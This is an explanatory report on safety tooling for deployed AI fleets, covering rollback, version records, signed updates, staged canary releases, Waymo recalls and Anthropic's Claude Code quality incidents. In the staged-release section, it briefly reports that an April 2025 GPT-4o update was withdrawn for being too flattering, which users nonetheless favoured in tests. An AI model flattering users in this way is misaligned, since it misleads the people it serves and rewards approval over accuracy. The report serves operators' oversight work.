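# Rollback, restoration and version control as safety tools for deployed AI fleets

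## What a deployed AI fleet is and how it can be changed

A deployed AI fleet is a set of many copies of one AI system that someone can update together. The copies may run in data centres, as with a chatbot that answers millions of people, or inside machines such as cars. An update is any change sent to them, such as a new feature, a repair or a different setting. An over-the-air update is one that reaches a device over a network, without a visit to a workshop.

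Companies have managed servers and phones this way for decades, and many of their practices carry over to AI, such as releasing updates gradually and keeping old versions available. AI systems are harder to manage because much of their behaviour comes from numbers learned during training, which no programmer can read line by line to find a fault.

### Four kinds of fleet

How much anyone can change depends on who can reach the copies.

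A hosted model runs on computers under its developer's control, and users send it requests over the internet. The UK AI Security Institute notes that the deployer of such a model fully controls the points of access and can add safeguards such as content filters. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used this control in June 2026 to suspend access to two of them. Customers could not keep using the two models because they had no copies of their own. Notices of the suspension still appear at the top of Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

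A robotaxi company owns its cars, so it can change them without asking anyone's permission, even after they are deployed. On April 20, 2026, an empty car run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, came to a flooded road in San Antonio and drove into the water at reduced speed (TTNews, 2026). Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps. All affected vehicles, potentially 3,791, had this interim change by the same day, according to *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Either the change reached the fleet within hours of the incident or it was already under way. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) attributes the quick rollout to ownership, because Waymo had no customers to notify first.

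Cars sold to customers are different because the maker writes the software but the customer has the car, perhaps out of range of a network. Owners of recalled cars usually have to book a visit to a dealership, though over-the-air updates now fix a growing number of faults, as The Conversation's *What are automotive over-the-air updates?* explains. One such update covered 1.1 million Teslas, according to InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Says NHTSA Needs To Stop Calling OTA Updates Recalls*. Aircraft belong in this group too, since the manufacturer has to go through the airline's maintenance staff to update them.

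Some developers publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, for anyone to download. The copies start out as alike as those in any other fleet, but nobody can update them together afterwards. Developers cannot recall them, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out, and users can remove the built-in safeguards by training the model further. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* counts thousands of such versions on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. A government could still act against the sites and cloud companies that supply the weights, as Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues. This would make new copies harder to get but would not erase existing ones.

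### The layers of a deployed system

Users see one product. Its operator sees several layers, most of which can change while the others stay as they are.

- Weights hold what the model learned in training. Two chatbots from one company, one quick and cheap and the other slower and more capable, usually differ in their weights.
- The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the operator gives the model before the user's input. A shop might tell its assistant to answer in French and never to promise a refund.
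- The harness is the software around the model that manages its tools, memory, context and settings. In a coding assistant, the harness opens the files and runs the tests.
- Safety classifiers are separate AI systems that look for misuse and stop the main model from responding, much as a spam filter keeps letters out of an inbox.
- Serving software takes in requests, shares them out among computers and runs the model. A chatbot that is "at capacity" on a busy morning has a problem here.
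- Maps tell a vehicle about roads it has not yet reached. A new map can mark a street as closed.
- Stored memory is whatever the system keeps from earlier work, such as a note that a user is allergic to nuts.

A model's name therefore only partly identifies the system a user is dealing with. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms for the newest versions. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. When Fable 5 launched, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered requests that a classifier caught in restricted fields. Fable 5 later returned from its suspension with a new classifier, which blocked the technique that had led to it in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security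 Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

Memory matters because a system with the same weights and different notes may behave quite differently. Anthropic had its models play a deck-building computer game with and without files for notes, and the notes improved Fable 5's play three times as much as they improved Opus 4.8's.

The best-documented case of problems caused by changes outside a model's weights concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Users complained in the spring of 2026 that its work had got worse, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. On March 4 the company lowered the default reasoning effort, roughly how long the model thinks before it answers, because long waits had made the program look frozen. On March 26 it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for over an hour,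 but a bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its earlier actions. On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Wider tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

Developers who used the models directly, rather than through Claude Code and its sister products, noticed nothing, because the serving layer was working properly. The programmer Simon Willison also attributes the fault to the harness rather than the models in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026). Each change had affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so from outside the combined effect looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic at first had difficulty distinguishing the reports from the usual complaints.

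### Why identical copies share faults

Copies of one AI system tend to make the same mistake when given the same situation, instructions and memory. Human drivers at a taxi firm have different habits, so one may brake late while another misjudges ice, and retraining either of them does nothing for the rest. ABC11's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026), citing NHTSA, reported that Waymo recalled cars in 2026 because they might drive into closed freeway construction zones, and that all of the recalled vehicles had the fault.

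An invented example shows how this affects risk. Suppose an odd road layout confuses 1% of human drivers, and 4,000 drivers encounter it. If they err independently, about 40 will make a mistake, and the number will almost never fall below 20 or rise above 60. If 4,000 identical cars instead run software with a 1% chance of containing that blind spot, the average number of mistakes is still 40, but either none of the cars will make the mistake or all of them will. Real fleets fall between these two cases because cars encounter different weather and traffic, and language models choose their words partly at random.

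Researchers call the general problem algorithmic monoculture, which Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalized in 2021. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarizes their work as showing that when institutions all use one model, its errors become perfectly correlated and the benefit of having many decision-makers disappears. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) draws on the same work to point out that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each institution that adopts it and still leave society worse off than many noisy, independent judges would.

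Shared faults also weaken the common safety measure of having one AI system check another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on the same model can fail simultaneously on the same inputs, so a second copy is a poor reviewer of the first. Using a reviewer from another company may help less than expected. In experiments with language-model agents in financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that the errors of two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than those of two weak models from the same company. Whether this holds outside financial markets is an open question.

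A fleet operator with a clearly better version may still be right to run it everywhere. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) finds that using many algorithms has an informational advantage over using one, provided that the one is no better than each of the many. Uniform copies are also far easier to repair than people, because one correction can fix every car that receives it, though one bad update can break them just as fast.

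### The available responses

An operator who finds a fault can stop the service or, less drastically, impose an operating restriction, which limits where, when or for what the fleet may work but leaves its software unchanged. The operator can also roll back to an earlier version, or fix forward by repairing the fault in a new version. Anthropic did both with Claude Code when it reversed the effort setting and the prompt line and fixed the memory bug in a new release. Restoration means rebuilding software, data or memory from a saved copy. Retirement withdraws a version permanently, usually after a notice called deprecation.

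The speeds below are rough, and assume an operator who has already found the fault and can reach the copies.

| Response | Speed | Reach | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the service | Minutes for a hosted model; longer for vehicles, which must halt safely | Every copy under the operator's control | Users lose everything, including what worked |
| Restrict operation | Hours to days | Copies whose limits the operator can set | Some places or uses go unserved, and the fault remains |
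| Roll back | Minutes to days, if the old version is ready to run | Copies that accept older software | Later repairs and improvements disappear |
| Fix forward | Days to months | Copies that receive updates | The fault may stay live during the work, and the new version may bring its own |
| Restore from backup | Hours to days, depending on the amount of data | Systems with a sound saved copy | Work since the last backup disappears |
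| Retire | Usually weeks or months of notice | Hosted copies; downloaded ones carry on | Users must move to another version |

Sending the change is often the quick part. Smith (2024), in *Over-the-air updates and regulatory recalls*, argues that remote updating turns decisions that once took weeks into ones that companies must make in seconds. In the Claude Code cases, however, Anthropic took 34 days to reverse the effort setting, 15 to correct the memory bug and four to remove the prompt line. Most of that time went on noticing a problem, deciding that it was one or finding its source.

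### What a recall is

In US vehicle law, a recall is the process for remedying a safety defect. According to NHTSA, a manufacturer that discovers such a defect must notify the regulator and the owners and fix it free of charge. The federal statute (section 30120 of GovInfo's *Title 49*) lets the manufacturer choose whether to repair the vehicle, replace it, or refund its price less depreciation. The repair can be a software update, so a recalled vehicle does not always have to be taken anywhere, although in ordinary speech a recall brings a product back to its maker.

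The word "recall" still misleads people. ABC11 at first reported that Waymo was pulling almost 4,000 robotaxis off the road, and had to correct the story. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has called the term "outdated & inaccurate" for what he considered a tiny software update. Smith, a law scholar, argues that an easy fix does not make the underlying danger less serious. He proposes keeping the word but distinguishing physical recalls from "virtual" ones, which he expects to reach close to 100% of the vehicles concerned.

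The term "recall" does not indicate whether cars have been fixed, as two recalls that Waymo filed on a single day in November 2026 show. Each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One concerned cars that did not respond properly to police officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had completed the update on November 6, about two weeks before it filed. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo had no remedy yet, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), and had stopped driving on freeways.

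The EU's AI Act applies the term "recall" to AI systems in general. Its definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, covers any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use, so switching off a hosted model could qualify.

### Cure and cause

The same process that improves a fleet can also harm it. The Claude Code change of March 26 was meant to improve efficiency, and it passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test before it reached users. Smith makes a similar point about the Boeing 737 MAX, where a software fix for a hardware problem introduced a new problem.

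Rolling back to an old version can reintroduce a fault that a later version removed. Two incidents in Phoenix on December 11, 2023 exposed a rare fault in Waymo's software. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) records that the whole fleet received a correction between December 20 and January 12, with no interruption to the service. When Waymo filed the recall in February 2024, its cars had already stopped using the faulty version, but reinstalling it would have put the fault back into every car.

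## Recording and signing what is running

An operator who goes back to old software, as Waymo could have done in 2024, has to know which versions contain a known fault and where each version is running. A version record holds this information by logging every change and what each copy in the fleet runs, layer by layer. Signing updates lets a device check that they come from someone entitled to send them.

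### What a version record holds

A complete record gives each layer an identifier and a cryptographic hash. The identifier is a name, such as "prompt 42". The hash is a short string calculated from the content. With SHA-256, a common method, the string has 64 characters whether the content is one sentence or a model of several hundred gigabytes, and changing a single comma produces a completely different string. People sometimes edit a file and forget to rename it, and the changed hash will reveal the edit.

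For each change, the record also needs:

- the date, and the share of the fleet that received it
- the person who approved it
- the test results
- the version it came from, and any later versions built from it.

Suppose a furniture shop hosts its own model and uses it for an agent that answers customers and pays refunds. On June 9, the agent's record might look like the table below, which shows only the first four characters of each hash.

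| Layer | Identifier | Hash | Running since | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Snapshot of March 3 | 9f2c | April 14 | 100% |
| System prompt | Prompt 41 | e05d | May 2 | 80% |
| System prompt | Prompt 42 | 1ab7 | June 8 | 20% |
| Harness | Release 3.8 | 77c1 | May 20 | 100% |
| Harness settings | Settings 7 (medium effort) | 5e90 | May 20 | 100% |
| Safety classifier | Filter 12 | c3e9 | April 14 | 100% |
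| Serving software | Build 610, for Nvidia chips | 4d08 | June 1 | 100% |
| Stored memory | Customer notes, copy of June 8 | b6f4 | June 8 | 100% |

The entry for prompt 42 would also record that it was made from prompt 41 by adding an instruction to give shorter answers, that the head of customer service approved it, and that it passed 391 of 400 test conversations, compared with 393 for prompt 41. It would also list prompt 43, a draft already based on prompt 42.

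Now 50 customers complain about wrong refunds. Prompt 42 handles a fifth of conversations, so about ten of the complaints should involve it if the prompt makes no difference. If 46 do, the prompt is probably the cause. The shop can then put everyone back on prompt 41 and hold back prompt 43, which probably has the same problem. If only ten do, the shop should look at something that all conversations share, such as the serving build of June 1. This works only if the shop logs which combination of layers produced each conversation.

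A single hash for the whole combination keeps such notes short. Android's Verified Boot, which checks a phone's system software as the phone starts, calculates one digest over the signed data for all the parts it covers. An outside party can compare that digest with a list of digests from known good systems. An AI operator could do the same by hashing the list of layer hashes and recording the result with every conversation.

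A deployed system may not be running the software its operator last sent. A car in an underground garage, for example, can miss an update. Under Uptane, a security standard for vehicle updates, each of the car's small computers signs a statement identifying the file it has installed, including the file's length and hashes. The car's main computer sends the collected statements to the maker, whose server checks them against its own inventory before choosing an update. UN Regulation 156 has its own identifiers for vehicle software, called software identification numbers.

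### The Claude Code decline of spring 2026

Someone who used Claude Code with Opus 4.6 that spring saw the same model name throughout. Readers can reconstruct what was running under that name from Anthropic's account of its three harmful changes.

| Period in 2026 | Default effort | Old reasoning after an idle hour | Length limits in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 4 | High | Kept | No |
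| March 4 to 25 | Medium | Kept | No |
| March 26 to April 6 | Medium | Cleared at every turn | No |
| April 7 to 9 | High | Cleared at every turn | No |
| April 10 to 15 | High | Bug fixed | No |
| April 16 to 19 | High | Bug fixed | Yes |
| From April 20 | High | Bug fixed | No |

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that the model's weights did not change. A record that listed only the model would therefore have had one entry for the whole period.

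Users had different problems on the same day. The effort change affected people who had kept the default setting, as most had, even though Anthropic explained the change in the program and later added a startup notice and a visible selector. The memory bug affected only people who returned to an idle session. On April 1, a user who had chosen high effort and worked without long breaks would have noticed nothing wrong. A colleague on the default setting who returned to a session from the day before would have had a model that reasoned less and lost its earlier reasoning. A week later, the colleague's model was reasoning more again, but the memory bug remained.

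Claude Code keeps text it has already processed in a cache, a temporary store that makes the next request cheaper. The memory bug kept removing parts of the conversation, so requests no longer matched the cache. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected, which they had reported as a separate problem.

Anthropic introduced the length limits on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, so anyone who switched to the new model got new weights and new instructions at once. Anthropic had written the limits for Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy, but they also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

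Many of Anthropic's own staff used a test version of the program instead of the one customers had, which made them less likely to notice the memory bug. Two unrelated experiments also hid it. One concerned message queues and ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week. Idle sessions are routine for some users, though Anthropic describes them as a corner case. Willison had 11 open when he wrote about the incident, and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones.

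The 3% drop that Anthropic measured in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 covers only one change, the length limits, on one test. Several weeks of testing before release had found no loss from the limits. The drop appeared only during the investigation, when the company removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did. Anthropic published no comparable figure for the memory bug, which may well have done more harm to the people it affected.

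Outsiders had to work from behaviour alone. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the model had shifted from researching first towards editing first. This is good evidence that something had changed, but it could not show which layer was responsible. A Reddit user reported that instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after April 20. Anthropic had announced that it removed one addition, so both accounts may be right. If Anthropic had published a hash for each version of the prompt, anyone could have seen when the prompt changed without seeing its text.

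A commenter quoted by InfoQ objected that Anthropic had published benchmark results obtained with an older prompt, and asked it to "at least tell users when the system prompt has changed". The request is reasonable, because a benchmark score applies only to the whole configuration that was tested, including the system prompt. In a statement to Fortune (2026), Anthropic rejected the suggestion that it had not been transparent and pointed to its published account of the causes, which appeared 50 days after the first change.

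Anthropic has since built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit, and has promised to test every change on each model separately. It also wants more of its staff to use the exact public version.

### The serving faults of 2025

A record of the weights, prompt and harness can still miss the cause of a fault. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving layer made Claude's answers worse, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

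- A routing error sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. It started on August 5 with about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to FAUN.dev, and reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.
- A wrong setting on servers with Google's AI chips, known as TPUs, corrupted some of the text that the models produced. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from August 25 to 28, and Sonnet 4 until September 2.
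- A hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates software into instructions for a chip, interfered with the step that picks out the most probable next words. Requests to Haiku 3.5 suffered for almost two weeks, and Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) later added Opus 3 to the models affected.

A fault that affects a small share of requests can still affect many users. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message routed to the wrong type of server, according to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). If 1% of messages are misrouted at random, someone who sends 36 messages has about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted (1 − 0.99³⁶ ≈ 0.30). An operator who looks only at the share of requests affected will therefore underestimate how many users are affected.

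The routing error was much rarer on Amazon's and Google's services, which sold the same models. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The repairs also reached the services on different dates.

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and aims for the same quality of answers on all of them. Each kind needs its own optimisations. The record for a hosted model therefore has to include the type of chip, the compiler version and the route a request took, none of which a customer can normally see.

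### Fixed snapshots and moving names

Customers of a hosted model have some control over the version they get, because developers often offer the same model under two kinds of name. A dated name refers to a snapshot, a version that does not change after release, while a moving name refers to whichever snapshot the developer currently recommends. In 2024, for instance, OpenAI moved the name "gpt-4o" from a snapshot dated May to one dated August, and programs that used that name switched without any change to their own code.

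A customer that pins a model version keeps getting the model it tested. The customer's instructions keep working as they did, and if answers suddenly get worse, it can rule out new weights as the cause. It can also try a newer snapshot on its own test cases and switch when staff are available to deal with problems.

A customer that stays on one snapshot misses improvements, including better resistance to misuse, until it switches to a newer one. It also has to watch for retirement dates, because a program tied to a withdrawn snapshot will stop working. The developer has more versions to maintain and may have to repair the same weakness in several of them.

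Pinning a model snapshot does not keep the other layers from changing. Customers who had chosen a dated version of Sonnet 4 in August 2025 were as exposed to the serving faults as anyone else. A dated name also does not prevent other software from misusing the component it refers to. In the Claude Code memory bug, the dated setting clear_thinking_20251015 worked correctly, but Claude Code requested it at every turn.

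A sensible arrangement for an important system is to fix the version in daily use and run test cases on the moving name, so that coming changes show up early. Customers who use the moving name everywhere should at least log the exact version behind each answer, where the developer reports it.

### What a signature proves

A hash shows that two files are the same, but not who made them. An attacker who can replace an update can usually replace the hash published beside it. A digital signature lets a device check who made the update, using a pair of keys, which are very large, mathematically linked numbers. The publisher keeps the private key secret and puts the public key into every device at the factory.

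1. The publisher calculates the hash of the update and writes it into a small file, along with the update's name, size and version number.
2. The publisher signs that file with the private key.
3. The device downloads the file and checks the signature with the public key. If anyone has altered the file, the check fails.
4. The device downloads the update, calculates its hash and compares the result with the signed one.
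5. If the two match, the device installs the update.

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key approved exactly this content, but not that the content is good. A signature on the Claude Code change of March 26 would have proved only that the change containing the bug came from Anthropic. Uptane's standard explicitly does not cover malicious code inside a trusted package or break-ins at the place where engineers build the software. A signature also does not show that an update is the latest, since old updates keep their valid signatures.

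### Dividing the power to sign

If one key can approve everything, whoever steals it controls the fleet. The Update Framework (TUF) is designed to limit the damage by dividing signing among four roles. Work on it began in 2009, after Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel found security flaws in all the popular programs for installing software on Linux.

| Role | What it signs | Where its keys should be |
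|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that devices should trust for every role | Offline |
| Targets | The names, sizes and hashes of the updates | Offline |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | Offline |
| Timestamp | A frequently renewed statement of which snapshot file is the latest | Online |

In TUF, a "snapshot" is a list of the files that belong together at one moment, rather than a saved copy of a model. The list prevents an attacker from combining files that the publisher never released together. AI operators have a similar reason to sign combinations, such as a model and its prompt, because a prompt written for one model may work poorly with another.

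Only the timestamp key has to be on a networked computer, because a program uses it automatically, and a thief can do little with it. The signed statements also expire, as TUF's *Roles and metadata* explains. An attacker who hides a repair by repeatedly showing a device the same old statement will be found out when that statement expires.

Each role can have several keys and require a minimum number of signatures, called a threshold. If a thief has a 1% chance of stealing any given key within a year, a maker with one key has a 1% chance of losing control. With three keys and a threshold of two, the chance drops to about 0.03%, and the maker can still sign if one key is lost or its holder is ill. This assumes that the thefts are independent, so keeping all three keys in one safe brings little benefit.

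A new list of root keys must be signed by enough keys from both the old set and the new one. If the old threshold is two and the new one is three, the list needs signatures from at least two old keys and three new ones. A device that has been switched off for years can follow this chain from one list to the next. If thieves obtain enough root keys to reach the threshold, there is no good remedy, and TUF advises assuming that they have already taken over the affected machines.

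Uptane adapts this design to cars, where different vehicles need different software, by using two repositories. People manage the Image repository, which holds the approved software and changes fairly rarely. The Director repository is mostly automatic and selects the software each car should install. The car's main computer accepts an update only if both repositories list the same length and hashes for it. Someone who breaks into the Director can therefore choose among approved updates but cannot add a new one. The least powerful computers in a car may check only the Director's instructions, so they have less protection.

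TUF works with any kind of file, so an operator could use it for weights or system prompts as well as ordinary programs.

### When a device refuses to go back

Old updates with valid signatures are useful to attackers. If version 7 has a known security hole and version 8 closes it, an attacker may try to make the device reinstall version 7. Downgrade protection prevents this with a counter. Every release has a number in its signed description, and the device stores the number of the installed release and rejects any release with a lower one.

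However, the device cannot distinguish a rollback by its maker from one by an attacker, so it blocks both. If version 8 turns out to make the brakes unreliable, the maker may want to reinstall version 7 in every car immediately, but the cars will block it.

The usual answer is to reissue the old content under a new, higher number. The maker takes the content of version 7, signs a new description that gives it the number 9, and sends it as an update. The car installs it because the number is higher. In the version record, release 9 should have the same content hash as release 7, which lets anyone confirm that it is the old software, including the old security hole.

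Uptane's deployment guide describes two ways for a maker to keep rollback possible. The maker can give every release the same counter value, since cars accept an equal number. Rollback is then easy, but an attacker who controls the Director can also do it, so the guide advises against this method. Alternatively, the maker can raise the counter whenever a return to older software would be dangerous. This is safer but slower in an emergency, because raising the counter on old software requires the offline keys, and the people who hold them must be available.

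Operators can also close a security hole in one release and wait until a later release to block returns to the vulnerable one. Joyner, McCune and colleagues explain how in *Design for Recovery*, a chapter based on their experience at Google. Each release has a security number, and each device stores the lowest security number it will accept. Suppose release 10 has a hole and security number 3. Release 11 closes the hole and has number 4, but devices still accept 3 because a security repair can have bugs of its own. Once release 11 has proved stable, release 12 raises the minimum to 4. Devices then refuse release 10 but can still go back to release 11.

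Android's Verified Boot follows the same principle on phones that keep two copies of the system. The phone raises its stored number only after the new copy has started successfully, so it can still run the old copy if the update fails.

Attackers can also target the counters. Someone who briefly controls the signing process could publish a release with the highest possible version number, and devices would then treat every genuine update as old. Operators using TUF can recover by replacing the timestamp and snapshot keys, which makes devices discard the version numbers they had stored for those roles. Some hardware records the minimum version by permanently burning fuses in a chip, so neither an attack nor a mistake by the manufacturer can be undone.

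For hosted models the conflict is milder, since the operator controls the servers and can decide which old versions are acceptable. For ordinary application software, Joyner and colleagues suggest a deny list of bad versions that the deployment system will not install. The list should also be stored outside the software it governs. Otherwise an attacker can roll back one permitted step at a time, to older releases with shorter lists, until they reach a version with a known vulnerability.

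All these counters rely on the assumption that versions can be ranked by safety. That is reasonable for a security hole, which is either open or closed. But a new driving model may handle floods better than its predecessor and roadworks worse, and someone at the company has to decide whether the flood fix is important enough to prevent a return to the older model.

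## Releasing an update in stages

A version record lets an operator find the copies that received a bad update. A staged rollout keeps the number of these copies small, because the operator sends the update to a small group first and checks the results before sending it to each larger group. Google's *Canarying Releases* reports that new software and changed settings trigger most of the company's incidents. According to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*, the navigation company Waze estimates that trying releases on a small group can prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those users would notice.

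### The stages

Engineers first test the new version on cases where they know what a good result looks like, such as sample conversations for a chatbot or simulated drives for a robotaxi. These tests miss some faults because engineers can't write cases for situations they haven't thought of.

The operator can then run the new version silently beside the old one. Both receive the same live requests, but users see only the old version's answers. This reveals crashes, delays and changed answers without exposing users to them. It cannot show how people would react to the new version, such as by asking a follow-up question after a confusing answer. Similarly, when new driving software is tested this way, the old software keeps steering, so the test cannot show how the new software would handle the results of its own decisions. If an agent pays refunds, the operator also needs to disconnect the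 new version's payment tools during the silent run, or customers may be paid twice.

The update next goes to the canary, a small group that is the first to actually use it, named after the birds miners took underground to warn them of gas. In Google's worked example, a new version fails on 20% of requests but handles only 5% of traffic, so 1% of all requests fail. This limits the harm to users but makes the fault easy to overlook in the overall error rate, so monitoring has to show each version's error rate separately.

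The operator should set the waiting times and the limits for halting before the rollout starts, when nobody is yet tempted to explain away a bad result. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide to a release tool that Netflix and Google built, suggests starting with a three-hour canary and checking it every hour. The tool gives each check a score out of 100. A score below 75 ends the canary immediately, and the last check must reach 95. Engineers can also mark a measure as critical, so that a bad result on it stops the release regardless of the other scores.

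A three-hour test may be long enough to catch a server that crashes, but it would have been a poor test for the Claude Code memory bug, which appeared only when someone returned to a session after an hour's break. Google also advises including busy periods in the test, because some faults appear only under heavy load, and running one canary at a time so that the effects of different canaries do not mix.

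A rollout plan for the furniture shop's customer service agent might look like this:

| Stage | Who gets the new version | Minimum wait | Halt if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent run | Nobody | 1 day | It crashes or tries to pay a refund that the rules forbid |
| Canary | 1% of customers | 2 days | Wrong refunds or complaints exceed those of the comparison group by a set margin |
| Second group | 10% | 5 days, including a weekend | As above, or answers become much slower |
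| Third group | 50% | 2 days | As above |
| Everyone | 100% | Old version stays ready for 2 weeks | As above, compared with the shop's fixed limits |

What an operator measures during a staged release matters as much as the stages themselves. Users favoured the April 2025 update to GPT-4o in a test, but OpenAI soon withdrew it because the model had become too flattering. People may like an answer that is wrong or bad for them, so an operator needs separate measures of accuracy and safety. Google recommends using perhaps a dozen measures at most, because frequent false alarms lead staff to ignore the canary or switch it off.

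### Choosing the canary and a comparison group

A canary should resemble the fleet it represents, and the simplest way to ensure this is to choose users at random. Employees and volunteers are easier to recruit, but they may use the product differently. Many of Anthropic's staff, for example, ran a test version of Claude Code. Testing robotaxis in Phoenix reveals little about how they drive in snow, so a canary for a national fleet needs some cars from each climate.

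The operator of a chatbot should assign each user, rather than each message, to a version. If a conversation switches between versions, an unclear answer from the new version may cause a bad exchange with the old one, which will then be wrongly recorded as a failure of the old version.

The operator also needs a randomly chosen comparison group that stays on the old version. Suppose a shop updates its agent on Monday morning and complaints rise from 1% of conversations to 1.5%. The new version may be worse, or people may complain more on Mondays. If complaints in the comparison group rise to 1.5% as well, the update is probably not responsible.

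Spinnaker's guide recommends comparing the canary with fresh copies of the old version, equal in number and launched at the same time. A newly started server is often slow until its caches fill, so a comparison with long-running servers would make the new version look slower than it is.

However, comparing the two groups misses problems that affect both equally. If a canary overloads a shared database, for example, both groups slow down by the same amount and the comparison shows no difference. Fixed limits, such as a maximum error rate for the whole service, catch these problems.

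### How many exposures a canary needs

An exposure is any occasion on which a fault could appear, such as one conversation. If the fault appears in a fraction *p* of exposures, and the exposures are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* exposures is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of finding the fault, (1 − *p*)ⁿ must equal 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is about −3 and, for small *p*, the denominator is about −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*. A fault that appears once in 1,000 exposures therefore takes about 3,000 exposures to find.

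By the same rule, if 3,000 exposures pass without a fault, the operator can be 95% confident that the true fault rate is below about one in 1,000. In a large fleet, a rate just under that limit may still mean many faults a day.

Suppose a chatbot has a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, and the canary handles 500,000 conversations a day. The operator can expect five faults on the first day, and the chance of at least one is over 99%. But if monitoring detects only one fault in ten, it will detect an average of one per million conversations, and the chance of detecting any that day is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%. Raising that chance to 95% takes three million conversations, or six days, by which time about 30 users will have encountered the fault. If monitoring detected half the faults, 600,000 conversations would be enough, which would take the canary little more than a day.

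Robotaxis accumulate exposures much more slowly. Suppose that new driving software makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 encounters with a school bus, a situation that has caused Waymo trouble. If each car meets one school bus a week, a canary of 150 cars needs 20 weeks to reach 3,000 encounters, while a fleet of 3,000 cars needs one week.

The company can expect about three dangerous mistakes while it looks for the fault, whether it releases the update to a small canary or to the full fleet. But the canary gives the company more time to react. If the company needs another week to stop the software after the first mistake, the canary will make an average of 0.15 more mistakes in that time, compared with three more for the full fleet.

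Few companies will wait 20 weeks for every release. They can simulate buses, test with a real one on a closed track, or route the canary cars past schools. If each of the 150 cars met a bus on every school day, the group would reach 3,000 encounters in four weeks. The encounters should be varied, because passing the same bus at the same stop 20 times is closer to one exposure than to 20.

The 3/*p* rule applies to faults that the old version does not have. More often both versions make some mistakes, and the operator wants to know whether the new one makes more. Suppose complaints follow 1% of conversations with the old version and 1.2% with the new one. A standard approximation for the number of conversations needed in each group is

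*n* ≈ 8 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

With *p*₁ = 0.01 and *p*₂ = 0.012, this gives roughly 44,000. Even then, the operator has only an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a test that raises a false alarm for 5% of harmless updates.

### Checking the results repeatedly

The 5% false-alarm rate holds only if engineers check the results once, at a sample size they chose beforehand. During a rollout, they want to check constantly so they can stop a bad version early. Each extra check increases the overall chance that random variation will cause a false alarm.

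In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) measured how often repeated testing caused false alarms at Netflix. They generated 100 pairs of data streams, with no real difference between the two streams in each pair, and tested after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per stream. Two standard tests, each set to a 5% false alarm rate, raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the 100 runs. A sequential test, which is designed for repeated testing, raised none.

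Sequential tests achieve this with wider margins of error, because the margins have to be right after every observation rather than at a single moment. Suppose engineers want to estimate what share of videos start within any given time. From 1,000 observations, the standard formula in the paper gives a margin of about 4.3 percentage points at 95% confidence, and the sequential formula gives about 8.7. With the sequential test, the engineers need around four times as much data for the same precision, but they can stop as soon as the evidence is clear.

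In one of Netflix's canaries, the test detected after about 65 seconds that videos were taking longer to start. In another, it detected after 11 seconds that fewer videos were starting at all. The company's earlier method would have needed 30 minutes or more. The test compares all the waiting times rather than only the averages, because delays most harm people whose connections are already slow. An AI operator has the same reason to compare more than averages, since an update can make a model slightly better for most users and much worse for a few.

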